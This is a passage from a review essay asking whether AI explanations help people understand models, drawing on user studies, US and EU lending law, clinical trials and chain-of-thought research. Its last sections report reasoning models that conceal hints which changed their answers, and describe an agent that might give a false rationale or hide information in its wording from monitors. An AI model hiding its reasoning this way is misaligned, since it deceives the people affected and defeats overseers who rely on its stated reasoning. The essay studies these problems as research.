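| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 0.5. Participants clearly did worse with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The difference between these two groups was negligible, probably because both were close to guessing. The experiment doesn't show whether a small loss of correctness matters, because the data comparing 85% with 100% are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 15 percentage points to a very slight rise.

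Few people in that group scored near the average of 0.690. Of the 51 who saw fully correct explanations, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others did no better than chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out what the AI was doing, rather than making everyone slightly worse at predicting it.

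Some people predicted the AI well without correctly stating its rule. Of the 23 people given fully correct explanations who predicted at least 16 curves, 12 named the rule, nine described the wrong pattern and two reported no pattern. Two others named the rule but predicted fewer curves. The 11 good predictors who did not name the rule may have learned to recognise the right shape without being able to describe it, or they may have answered carelessly because an abstract pattern is hard to put into a sentence. Good predictions may be enough for someone who only needs to anticipate a model, but a developer who has to repair it or tell a regulator what it does needs to know the rule.

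Baer and colleagues can't say why so many people failed even when the explanations were fully correct. Part of the reason may be that a heatmap shows which parts of the input the AI used but not how it used them. Rudin made the same objection to saliency maps. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the highlighted regions and didn't mention the curve.

The task was artificial, so nobody could succeed by using prior knowledge. In earlier experiments with photographs, participants could often recognise the bird or the building, so they might have scored well without using the explanation. The artificial task also allowed the researchers to change how correct the heatmaps were without changing how they looked. Baer and colleagues review a study in which Colin and colleagues used forward simulation with several real methods for explaining images. That study found no clear link between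 the methods' correctness scores and how well people predicted the model, but the heatmaps also differed in complexity, which may have hidden a link.

However, the experiment didn't use a real model or a real explanation method, and real methods make mistakes other than shifting a region sideways. The rule was simple, and half the participants finished within about 12 minutes. Every group received explanations, so the results don't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. The imaginary AI was also always right about the curves, whereas a bank's network can be wrong about who will repay. A faithful explanation would then accurately describe a bad rule. We can't use the 0.690 to estimate how a loan officer would do with SHAP. But the experiment shows that people can receive fully correct explanations of a simple rule and still fail to learn it.

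### Understanding, decisions and satisfaction

Other researchers have compared people with and without an explanation, but they measured different things. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applicants from eleven facts about each. Participants first decided alone, and could then change their decision after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. The others could also consult explanations, including SHAP and counterfactuals, through a dashboard, one of two scripted chatbots, or an assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

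In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to start drawing a US Social Security pension. After each practice case they saw the right answer. One group saw nothing else, and a second group also received an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third group received a reason, for example that this person will live a long time and so should wait for higher monthly payments. All three groups then took a test without explanations.

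In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted the settings of a simulated machine until it produced a soft-boiled egg. The starting values came from Bayesian optimisation, which tries some settings, builds a rough model of how the rest would perform, and uses that model to choose what to try next. Participants cooked three eggs without explanations, then three with a chart, a set of rules or a short text that told them which settings to change.

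In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts produced by SHAP, LIME and other methods. Each participant saw the charts both with and without written explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

| Study | What participants could do | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 62% correct loan decisions with advice alone, 63% to 67% with explanations; no significant difference | In three of the four groups with explanations, the system seemed more understandable and predictable |
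| Shymanski and colleagues | Average error of 2.87 years with no explanation, 3.05 with empty ones, 2.52 with reasons | Equal satisfaction with the AI agent, whether its explanations were empty or gave reasons |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 29% perfect eggs without explanations, 54% with them | Understanding of the machine rose from 3.12 to 3.70 out of 5 |
| Truss and colleagues | Not tested | Understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust from 3.76 to 4.01 |

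The egg experiment had the most favourable result, but it is weak evidence about understanding. For the ostrich egg, participants read instructions to set the yolk-to-white ratio between 0.6 and 0.7 (the machine allowed 0.4 to 1), the egg's temperature between 32 and 34 degrees (0 to 35) and the yolk's between 61 and 62 (60 to 90). Together, the three hints left about one in 3,000 of the possible combinations to search. A participant could follow them without learning anything about how the machine worked. Participants also always did the eggs with explanations second, after practising on the others. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to limit the effect of practice, but people could still have become better at using the machine.

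Shymanski and colleagues came closer to testing understanding, because participants had to manage new cases without help. Reasons clearly worked better than empty explanations, but it is less certain that they worked better than no explanation. The group given reasons earned significantly more bonus pay than the group given no explanation, but its average error was not significantly smaller (p = 0.073), even though both figures came from the same answers. Participants were also learning about pensions more than about an AI system, although the two were almost the same here because the reasons described the calculator that produced the right answers.

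Truss and colleagues measured understanding by asking people whether they agreed with the statement "I understand how the model works". Agreement rose in all seven situations they tried, most among people who rarely used explanation tools. But the texts contained more than explanations. One, about a heatmap for finding faulty circuit boards, told readers that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That could make someone trust the model without understanding it any better.

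Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. It found that explanations had a statistically significant positive effect on users' performance, although the effect seems to depend on the explanation, the task and the user's expertise. An average like this is hard to interpret without knowing what each experiment compared. People who receive AI advice with an explanation may do better than people working alone simply because the advice is good. A study by He and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the advice to everyone.

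Effects on different outcomes also shouldn't be averaged together. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, fully correct explanations raised people's prediction accuracy by 0.87 standard deviations compared with explanations that were 55% correct. In the study by Truss and colleagues, the added text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.47 standard deviations, on a different kind of scale. An average of the two effects wouldn't measure either prediction accuracy or self-rated understanding.

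### Feeling that one understands

Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that explanations can easily leave people with this belief. Among participants given explanations that were 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing and only two of its 48 members could name the rule. Among those given fully correct explanations, 59% agreed.

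People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to the accuracy of their predictions. With fully correct explanations, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. With less correct explanations, the correlations mostly fell to around zero, so the ratings were least informative in the groups where a warning would have been most useful. These participants had no way of knowing that their explanations were inaccurate, so they could not have told a wrong heatmap from a confusing one.

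Similarly, in the pension experiment, people's satisfaction with the agent was unrelated to how well they did on the test. Their satisfaction with the practice session was related to their score, but that satisfaction seems to have reflected their own success more than the quality of what they had read. A company that surveyed its customers' satisfaction could easily conclude that an empty explanation was good enough.

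Testing people may correct their illusion of understanding. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people without expertise overestimated what they had learned from explanations of individual decisions, then lowered their ratings after taking a test. Researchers may therefore get higher ratings if they ask for them before a test rather than after it.

### Relying on wrong advice

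Users of a decision system need to know when to ignore it. In the study by He and colleagues, participants sometimes gave the right answer before the AI advised the wrong one. Those who saw only the advice kept their right answer 57% of the time on average. The figure was 29% with the dashboard, 23% and 26% with the two scripted chatbots, and 11% with the GPT-4 assistant.

Explanations also made people more willing to accept good advice. When the AI was right, participants who were wrong switched to the right answer 35% of the time with advice alone and 48% to 60% of the time with explanations, though only one of the scripted chatbots had a statistically clear effect. The gain from accepting good advice and the loss from accepting bad advice largely cancelled out, so the accuracy of decisions hardly changed.

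The explanations made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is what a bank employs reviewers to do. A bank might still consider this harmless, or even useful, because participants were right 64.5% of the time across all the groups and would have done better to follow the AI every time. But a bank that wanted its reviewers to do that could save money by not having people review the decisions.

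He and colleagues think the likely cause is that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. People who reported more understanding and trust did rely on the AI more, but the experiment didn't measure the illusion directly. The assistant may also have persuaded people simply because it wrote well. Its users took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 for people with advice alone, so some may have been too tired to argue. The researchers added the assistant after registering their plan for the study, so its result particularly needs repeating. The results with the dashboard and the scripted chatbots were in the same direction.

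According to the paper's summary, the chatbots gave people a better understanding than the dashboard, but the researchers' own test found no significant difference. When they compared the facts each participant considered most important with SHAP's ranking, the group with the GPT-4 assistant agreed with it least. This is only a partial test of understanding, since SHAP's ranking is one of several defensible ones, but it gives no reason to think a more fluent conversation taught people more.

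Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and we don't know whether explanations by newer models would reduce this kind of overreliance or increase it. Truss and colleagues found that people trusted a model's predictions more after reading GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations, but didn't test whether people noticed wrong predictions.

Some other measures have worked better. He and colleagues cite experiments in which a short tutorial about an AI's limitations, or a design that made people think harder about the explanation, reduced overreliance. In a similar test, one of their own scripted chatbots reminded participants of the facts they had relied on in their first decision and invited them to compare these with the explanation. This chatbot made no significant difference to trust or to how well people judged when to rely on the AI.

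### When explanations do help

In the pension experiment, a good explanation told people that someone who will live longer should file later, a relationship they could use again. The empty explanation contained nothing to help with the next case. Baer and colleagues' heatmaps were in between, because people could learn the rule from them but had to discover it themselves.

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, extended this idea to people who use two related models. A model for heart disease and one for diabetes may treat body weight in the same way, while chest pain counts for more in heart disease. People who learn the first model may wrongly apply it to the second, or they may have to memorise two separate lists. Wang and colleagues instead explained how to turn one list of weights into the other. In symbols,

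w₂ = A × w₁ + b

where w₁ and w₂ are the lists of weights for the first and second model, and A and b describe the changes. Their method keeps the number of changes small so that people can remember them. If the bank had a second points table for credit cards, for example, it could say that the table is the same as for loans except that a missed payment costs 80 points instead of 40.

Participants' decisions matched the second model more closely than those of people who received separate explanations or an explanation of only one model. They also remembered its factors better and described the differences between the two models better, though this took more mental effort. This is one of the more convincing positive results because it concerns what people could do and recall. But the explanations were simple weighted sums, and a large network may have no accurate explanation of that kind.

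The egg experiment suggests that explanations can be useful even to people who don't understand the system. Like the writer with a spelling corrector, participants could see immediately whether a change had worked, so a list of settings to try was enough. A loan officer gets no such feedback, so it matters more that she understands the model, and it would be more dangerous for her to believe wrongly that she does.

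### Whether poor studies explain the weak results

Defenders of explanations could blame the experiments. Of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues confirmed as human studies, thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used students in place of the doctors or pilots the explanations were meant for. Participants in the larger experiments were mostly strangers recruited online and paid for a single short session. In Truss and colleagues' study, only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, though their results were very similar to those of the full group.

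This objection has some merit. A small or careless experiment can easily miss a real benefit, and the pension experiment may have missed one when it compared reasons with no explanation. Experts who use a system every day could also learn things from its explanations that a novice would miss in twelve minutes.

But many of the faults that Suh and colleagues describe would make explanations look better than they are. Some studies only asked people whether they thought a method was explainable. Others asked them to choose between the new explanation and one with grammatical or logical errors. Among the larger experiments, performance improved most in the egg study, where practice could have helped. Baer and colleagues and He and colleagues both assigned people to groups at random and registered their hypotheses in advance, and their results were much less encouraging. Inattention can't easily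 explain the overreliance in the loan experiment either, because all the participants in that analysis had passed the attention checks. A weak study might fail to detect a benefit, but in that experiment people with explanations gave up correct answers far more often than people without them.

Poor studies probably explain some of the uncertainty, but not the gap between what people feel and what they can do, because the better experiments found it too. The strongest part of the objection is that these experiments show only how people react when they first encounter an explanation. After a year, a loan officer might have learned how the network tends to behave, or she might have stopped reading the explanations.

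An experiment lasting several weeks could help settle this. Researchers would give some loan officers only the AI's advice, while others would also get empty explanations or real ones. They would include cases in which the AI was wrong, and later test everyone on new applications without explanations. Baer and colleagues also suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of its explanations separately. Researchers could then see whether people notice that a model is following a bad rule when a faithful explanation shows it.

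## What do explanations achieve in lending, medicine and other working systems?

Companies usually produce explanations for some purpose beyond teaching people how a model works. A developer may want one to find a fault, a consultant to reassure a client, and a bank to comply with the law. An explanation might serve any of these purposes even if its reader can't predict the model's outputs, so the weak laboratory results don't settle whether explanations are worth producing at work.

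### Who uses explanation methods, and for what

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who had tried to explain models that process text, such as programs that detect hate speech or match CVs to jobs. Ten worked in industry and five at universities. All 15 used perturbation-based methods, which alter the input and record how the output changes. Eight mentioned SHAP and seven mentioned LIME. Only four said their methods were sufficient for their goals.

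Most of them wanted to justify a model's output to someone else. Some had clients, including doctors, who were afraid to use a model without explanations. Others needed to comply with regulations, and several wanted to know why a model had made an unexpected decision so they could fix the model. Seven had worked on projects where explainability was a main requirement, often in finance or medicine.

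The interviewees also explained why the methods disappointed them. An explanation that made sense to an engineer could mean little to the client. Engineers had no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and sometimes they didn't know enough about the subject to judge, as when a language engineer tried to interpret explanations of a model's decisions about medical texts. Large language models were also too big for the usual methods to be practical. The interviews ended in September 2024. The researchers contacted 94 experts, of whom only 14 were interested in taking part, and found a fifteenth through a referral. The proportions may therefore not hold for the industry as a whole.

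The 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed were much more positive, and most said that explanations had helped. The two results are compatible, because a method can help people without being enough for them to reach their goal. Respondents could choose more than one aim. Twenty had wanted to understand patterns in their data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model, while only three mentioned compliance. Fifteen had found it difficult to explain the results to end users, and only four had tested their explanations on users.

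Older research found a similar division between developers and everyone else. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people in some thirty organisations. They found that most of the explanations in use went to engineers who were debugging a model, and few went to the people the model affected. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists about common explanation tools, and even in this group few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

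A misleading explanation is easier to catch when it is used to debug a model than when it is used to reassure a client. If an explanation leads a developer to the wrong part of the data, her repair won't work, and she will find out when she tests the model again. A client who trusts a model because of a misleading chart may not discover the mistake for years.

### From a loan score to a letter

US law requires lenders to explain refusals whether or not they use AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the lender either to state its specific principal reasons for a refusal or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach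 a qualifying score is not enough, so the bank in the loan example can't simply write that the woman scored 330 and needed 350.

The bank has to choose which facts to name. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts several methods. For example, the bank can compare her points for each factor with the average among all applicants, or among those who only just passed, and name the factors on which she fell furthest below it.

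These methods can produce different letters. Suppose we use the points table, with its parameters of 2, 5 and −40, and the same average applicant as in the SHAP example. Suppose also that applicants who only just passed have, on average, earnings of 31,000, six years in their jobs and 0.9 missed payments.

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
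|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 90 | 30 | 62 | 2 |
| Years in job | 10 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −10 | 30 | −36 | 4 |

If the bank compares her with all applicants, her main problems are income and the missed payment. If it compares her with applicants who only just passed, her main problem is how long she has been in her job. Both letters would be true, and both methods are acceptable under the commentary. For a points table, SHAP would calculate the same shortfalls as the first method, with the signs reversed. A bank that uses three factors can avoid the choice by listing them all, but this isn't useful for a bank that uses a hundred, because according to the commentary more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

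The commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is obscure, as with "age of automobile". If the bank's network refused the woman mainly because of her postcode, a letter that gave her missed payment as the reason would break the rule.

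The rule is much less demanding about usefulness. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so a letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. The woman's letter might list only "income" and "missed payments". She could use it to correct a mistake, such as a missed payment that belonged to somebody with a similar name. But she wouldn't learn that she was only 20 points short, or that 10,000 more in income would have made up the difference. A counterfactual explanation would tell her this, but the rule doesn't require one.

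If the bank used a credit score from a credit-reporting company, another law requires it to also give her that score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five in some cases). Those factors explain the company's score, not the bank's decision, and according to the commentary, listing them does not satisfy the bank's duty to give reasons for the refusal.

If the bank uses the points table, it can prove that its reasons are accurate. Both of the commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own score, which a neural network doesn't assign. A bank that uses a neural network has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP, and other methods may disagree, as they did for the data scientist who saw a bankruptcy count both for and against the same refusal. The bank could therefore send an inaccurate letter without knowing it, and neither the applicant nor a regulator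 who saw only the letter could tell.

### The US duty after 2025

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars about lenders that use complex algorithms. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told them not to pick reasons from the checklist on the bureau's sample forms unless those were the accurate and specific reasons for the credit decision. NASCUS's *Circular 2023-03*, a summary by an association of US credit-union supervisors, adds that lenders had the same duty however complex their technology. It describes the notices that give these reasons as a way for people to understand a decision, improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes.

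The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) says that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" and that the bureau is also reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. But the circulars only interpreted the law, and the duty to give specific reasons is in the regulation itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns refusal notices. One removes the "effects test", which could make a lending practice unlawful because of its unequal effect on different groups.

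American lenders must therefore still give refused applicants accurate reasons. They have less official guidance on how to find those reasons in a complicated model, and less reason to expect the bureau to check.

The Reserve Bank of India's 2003 Fair Practices Code for lenders similarly required banks to give refused applicants the main reasons in writing. Like the American rule, it concerns the reasons for a decision, not how a model works.

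### What EU law requires

European law sets a more ambitious aim. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this phrase means in a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month.

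In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a phone operator refused a contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court held in October 2019 that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The city authority responsible for enforcing the decision refused to do so, saying the company had already told her enough, and CK sued again. The Vienna court hearing her second case suspected that the company's information was wrong, because the score it had disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

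The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what CK would need. His list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

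The Court of Justice did not adopt this as the general standard. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the judgment requires a company to describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. A formula alone would not be enough, because most people couldn't follow it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information contains a trade secret, it must submit the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

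According to the Court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". This goes well beyond the American rule. "Income" and "missed payments" might satisfy Regulation B, but alone they would hardly show the refused woman how the bank had used her data. Telling her that the bank would have accepted her if her income had been 10,000 higher would come closer. But even a true counterfactual describes the model's behaviour at only two points and might not reveal the procedure and principles behind the rest of its behaviour.

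The Court's standard concerns what the person can understand, but judges will normally apply it by reading a document. They can see that a formula is too technical or that "equal weighting" is too vague. Finding out whether applicants understood a clearer text would require testing them, which researchers rarely do.

The right also applies only to automated decisions. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* refers to an earlier judgment, SCHUFA, under which producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. If the loan officer had looked at the network's score but relied mainly on other evidence, the woman who was refused the loan might not have this right.

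Article 86 of the EU's AI Act helps to fill this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a human makes the final decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. She could learn, for example, that the officer had treated a low score as decisive. The article doesn't expressly require an account of how the network calculated the score, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

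It is less clear when people can use Article 86. The Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review gives the new date for credit assessment as 2 December 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, lists the postponed provisions as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter and isn't among the listed exceptions, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that the right doesn't cover any of them before then, and a court may have to decide.

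### Clinicians and validation

A refused applicant wants to dispute a past decision, but a doctor has to decide whether to follow a model's advice about a patient. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that the explanation methods then available gave doctors false hope of judging such advice well.

Their main example is a heatmap on a chest X-ray that a model has classified as showing pneumonia. The highlighted region may contain signs of infection, but it may also contain the edge of the heart and other details irrelevant to the diagnosis. The map doesn't show which of these the model used. A doctor will naturally assume that the model used the signs she would have looked for, so the map may increase her confidence without giving her any evidence. She also has no measure of how often such maps are wrong, so she has to judge both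 an uncertain classification and an uncertain map.

Ghassemi and colleagues therefore think that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, testing a model on many patients, including patients from other hospitals and from groups for which it might work poorly. Doctors already accept some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully knows how. Ghassemi and colleagues still think explanations are useful, mainly to developers and auditors who look for faults across many cases.

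One reply is that validation can miss a fault that is also present in the test records. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a readable, rule-based model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It had learned that asthma *lowered* the risk. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would only have confirmed the pattern. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule, and they worried that a more accurate neural network for the same task had learned the same pattern in a form nobody could read.

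This case shows that validation isn't enough, but it isn't evidence for heatmaps, because the researchers learned about the asthma problem from a model they could read directly, before anyone used it on patients. The case supports Rudin's argument for interpretable models and the view of Ghassemi and colleagues that developers can use explanations to find faults. It doesn't show that a doctor with a few minutes and one patient could find them too.

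*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians in the United States diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the advice came with a heatmap.

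In other cases the model was deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heatmaps then highlighted parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a chance to notice the bias. Biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the heatmaps gave little or no protection against the biased advice.

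The participants read about past patients online instead of treating them, and they did not have months on a ward to learn how a model behaves. The experiment also used image heatmaps, which are among the least informative explanations. It is still good evidence against relying on such maps as a safeguard, because the participants were the professionals who would use them and the fault was crude. The explanations made no clear difference to the harm in this experiment, whereas in the loan experiment by He and colleagues they made people more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice.

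### Debugging, compliance and contesting a decision

In practice, explanations work best for debugging. The practitioners who responded to Moshkovitz and colleagues often used them for this, and researchers have published examples, such as the classifier that relied on the word "Posting" and the one that made mistakes because of neckties. An explanation only has to suggest where to look, because the developer can confirm the fault in another way. She can also try several explanations and discard the ones that don't help.

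A few accurate words can satisfy a lender's duty to explain under American law. They are easy to produce with a readable model, but it is uncertain whether a lender can produce them with a neural network. The European standard is higher, but a company can still meet it with a document that some customers will not understand. An explanation written mainly to satisfy a regulator may tell customers as little as the law allows. Industry practitioners told Dhaini and colleagues that they struggled to work out what rules such as the AI Act required, so some companies may not know whether their explanations comply.

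Someone who wants to contest a decision may need only a short list of the true reasons for it if one of the facts is wrong. But if the facts are right and the rule is unfair or badly applied, she has to compare her treatment with other people's, and an explanation of her own case won't let her do that. The Viennese expert's list of other scores would have allowed her to do so. A regulator with access to the model could make the comparison for thousands of applicants at once, which seems more realistic than expecting each of them to do it.

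CK's case also shows that a right to an explanation helps people little without enforcement. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in her favour and the ruling in Luxembourg, and few people would pursue a 10-euro phone contract for so long.

None of this evidence shows that the people who use these systems understand the models. Dhaini and colleagues asked whether methods met people's goals, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked whether the methods helped, and Jabbour and colleagues measured diagnoses. None asked users to predict what a model would do with a new case.

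A bank could run such a test cheaply. It could ask a sample of refused applicants, after they had read their letters, what change they thought would have got them the loan, then make that change to each application and run the model again. The share of applicants who were right would directly measure whether the letters had given them an understanding they could use.

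## How well are the large language models in use today understood?

The bank's network turned one form into one score, while a large language model produces text in response to text. Companies now use these models as agents that search records, run programs and send messages. Suppose the bank replaces its network with an agent that reads each application, requests a credit report, compares the two and writes to the applicant. The woman the bank turned down would still want to know why, but the reason would now be somewhere in a long series of texts and actions.

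### Feature attribution and long texts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program picks one of the more likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. SHAP or a gradient method could explain one of these steps by giving every earlier token a share of the result. If the application and the credit report take up 2,000 tokens and the agent writes another 1,000, explaining every step would produce about 2.5 million shares.

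Most of these shares would be irrelevant to the woman's question. The strongest influence on "unable to lend" may be the phrase "high risk", which the agent wrote two lines earlier, and she wants to know where "high risk" came from. Tools add another difficulty, because the agent chooses which records to request and an attribution for the letter leaves out those it never requested. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) lists complicated outputs, interactive use and a tendency to produce convincing falsehoods among the reasons language models are especially hard to explain.

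A counterfactual test can still answer a narrow question, such as whether a higher income would change the decision. The bank can run the agent again with a higher income on the form, but it has to repeat this many times because the same input can produce different texts. For a fuller explanation, people rely on what the model writes about its own reasoning and on what researchers find inside it.

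### How a model writes a chain of thought

A chain of thought is text that a language model writes as its reasoning before it answers. Users first got models to write this text by showing them worked examples. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to write it at length. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of text that led to right answers more likely.

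Writing out intermediate steps helps a model because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. A calculation too long for one pass can be spread over many tokens, with the intermediate results kept in the text. But the text isn't guaranteed to be a record of the computation. MYCIN's explanations replayed the rules the program had used, whereas a chain of thought is another output of the same network, and it doesn't show the thousands of activations behind each token.

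*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The bank's agent might decide to refuse the woman because of her postcode, then write a plausible argument about her missed payment. It might need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't describe that computation. It might also encode information in its word choice that a human reader wouldn't notice.

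Each of these needs its own test. Researchers can plant a clue and check whether the text mentions it, damage the text and see whether the answer changes, or reword it and see whether the model does worse. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests.

### The hint experiments

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata and information from an unethical source. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

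Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude's chains of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed account was not evidence of a faithful one. Chen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for exploiting the hints. The models learned to exploit them, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

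These models are now old, and results for later ones vary widely. Young tested 12 models whose parameters are public, giving each 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the rate at which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

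The type of hint mattered too. Across all the models, chains of thought acknowledged only 35.5% of the consistency hints. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A developer who tested only harmful hints would greatly overestimate how often the model acknowledges hints in general.

The rates also depend on who or what classifies the cases. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A five-point gap between two models therefore means little, but the fifty-point gap between the best and worst is too large to dismiss. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such clues significantly more often than older designs without reasoning training.

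### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out and still be correct in what it does say. The computation in a network spreads over many units at once, so any account in sentences has to compress it. They tested three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the chains they examined did not mention the hint. When they replaced each of these chains with three dots, the answer changed in many cases, so the text had contributed to the original answer.

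Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many chains for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra chains made little difference. They conclude that much of what looks like unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

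The distinction is sound, but the figure of 90% is less reassuring than it looks because it covers sixteen attempts. A model that mentioned the hint in only one chain out of eight would have an 88% chance (1 − (7/8)¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in sixteen, but someone who read a single chain would miss the hint seven times in eight. An account that left out the refused woman's postcode would mislead her nearly as much as a false one, even if everything in it were true.

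Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something closer to understanding. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted how it would answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

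NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

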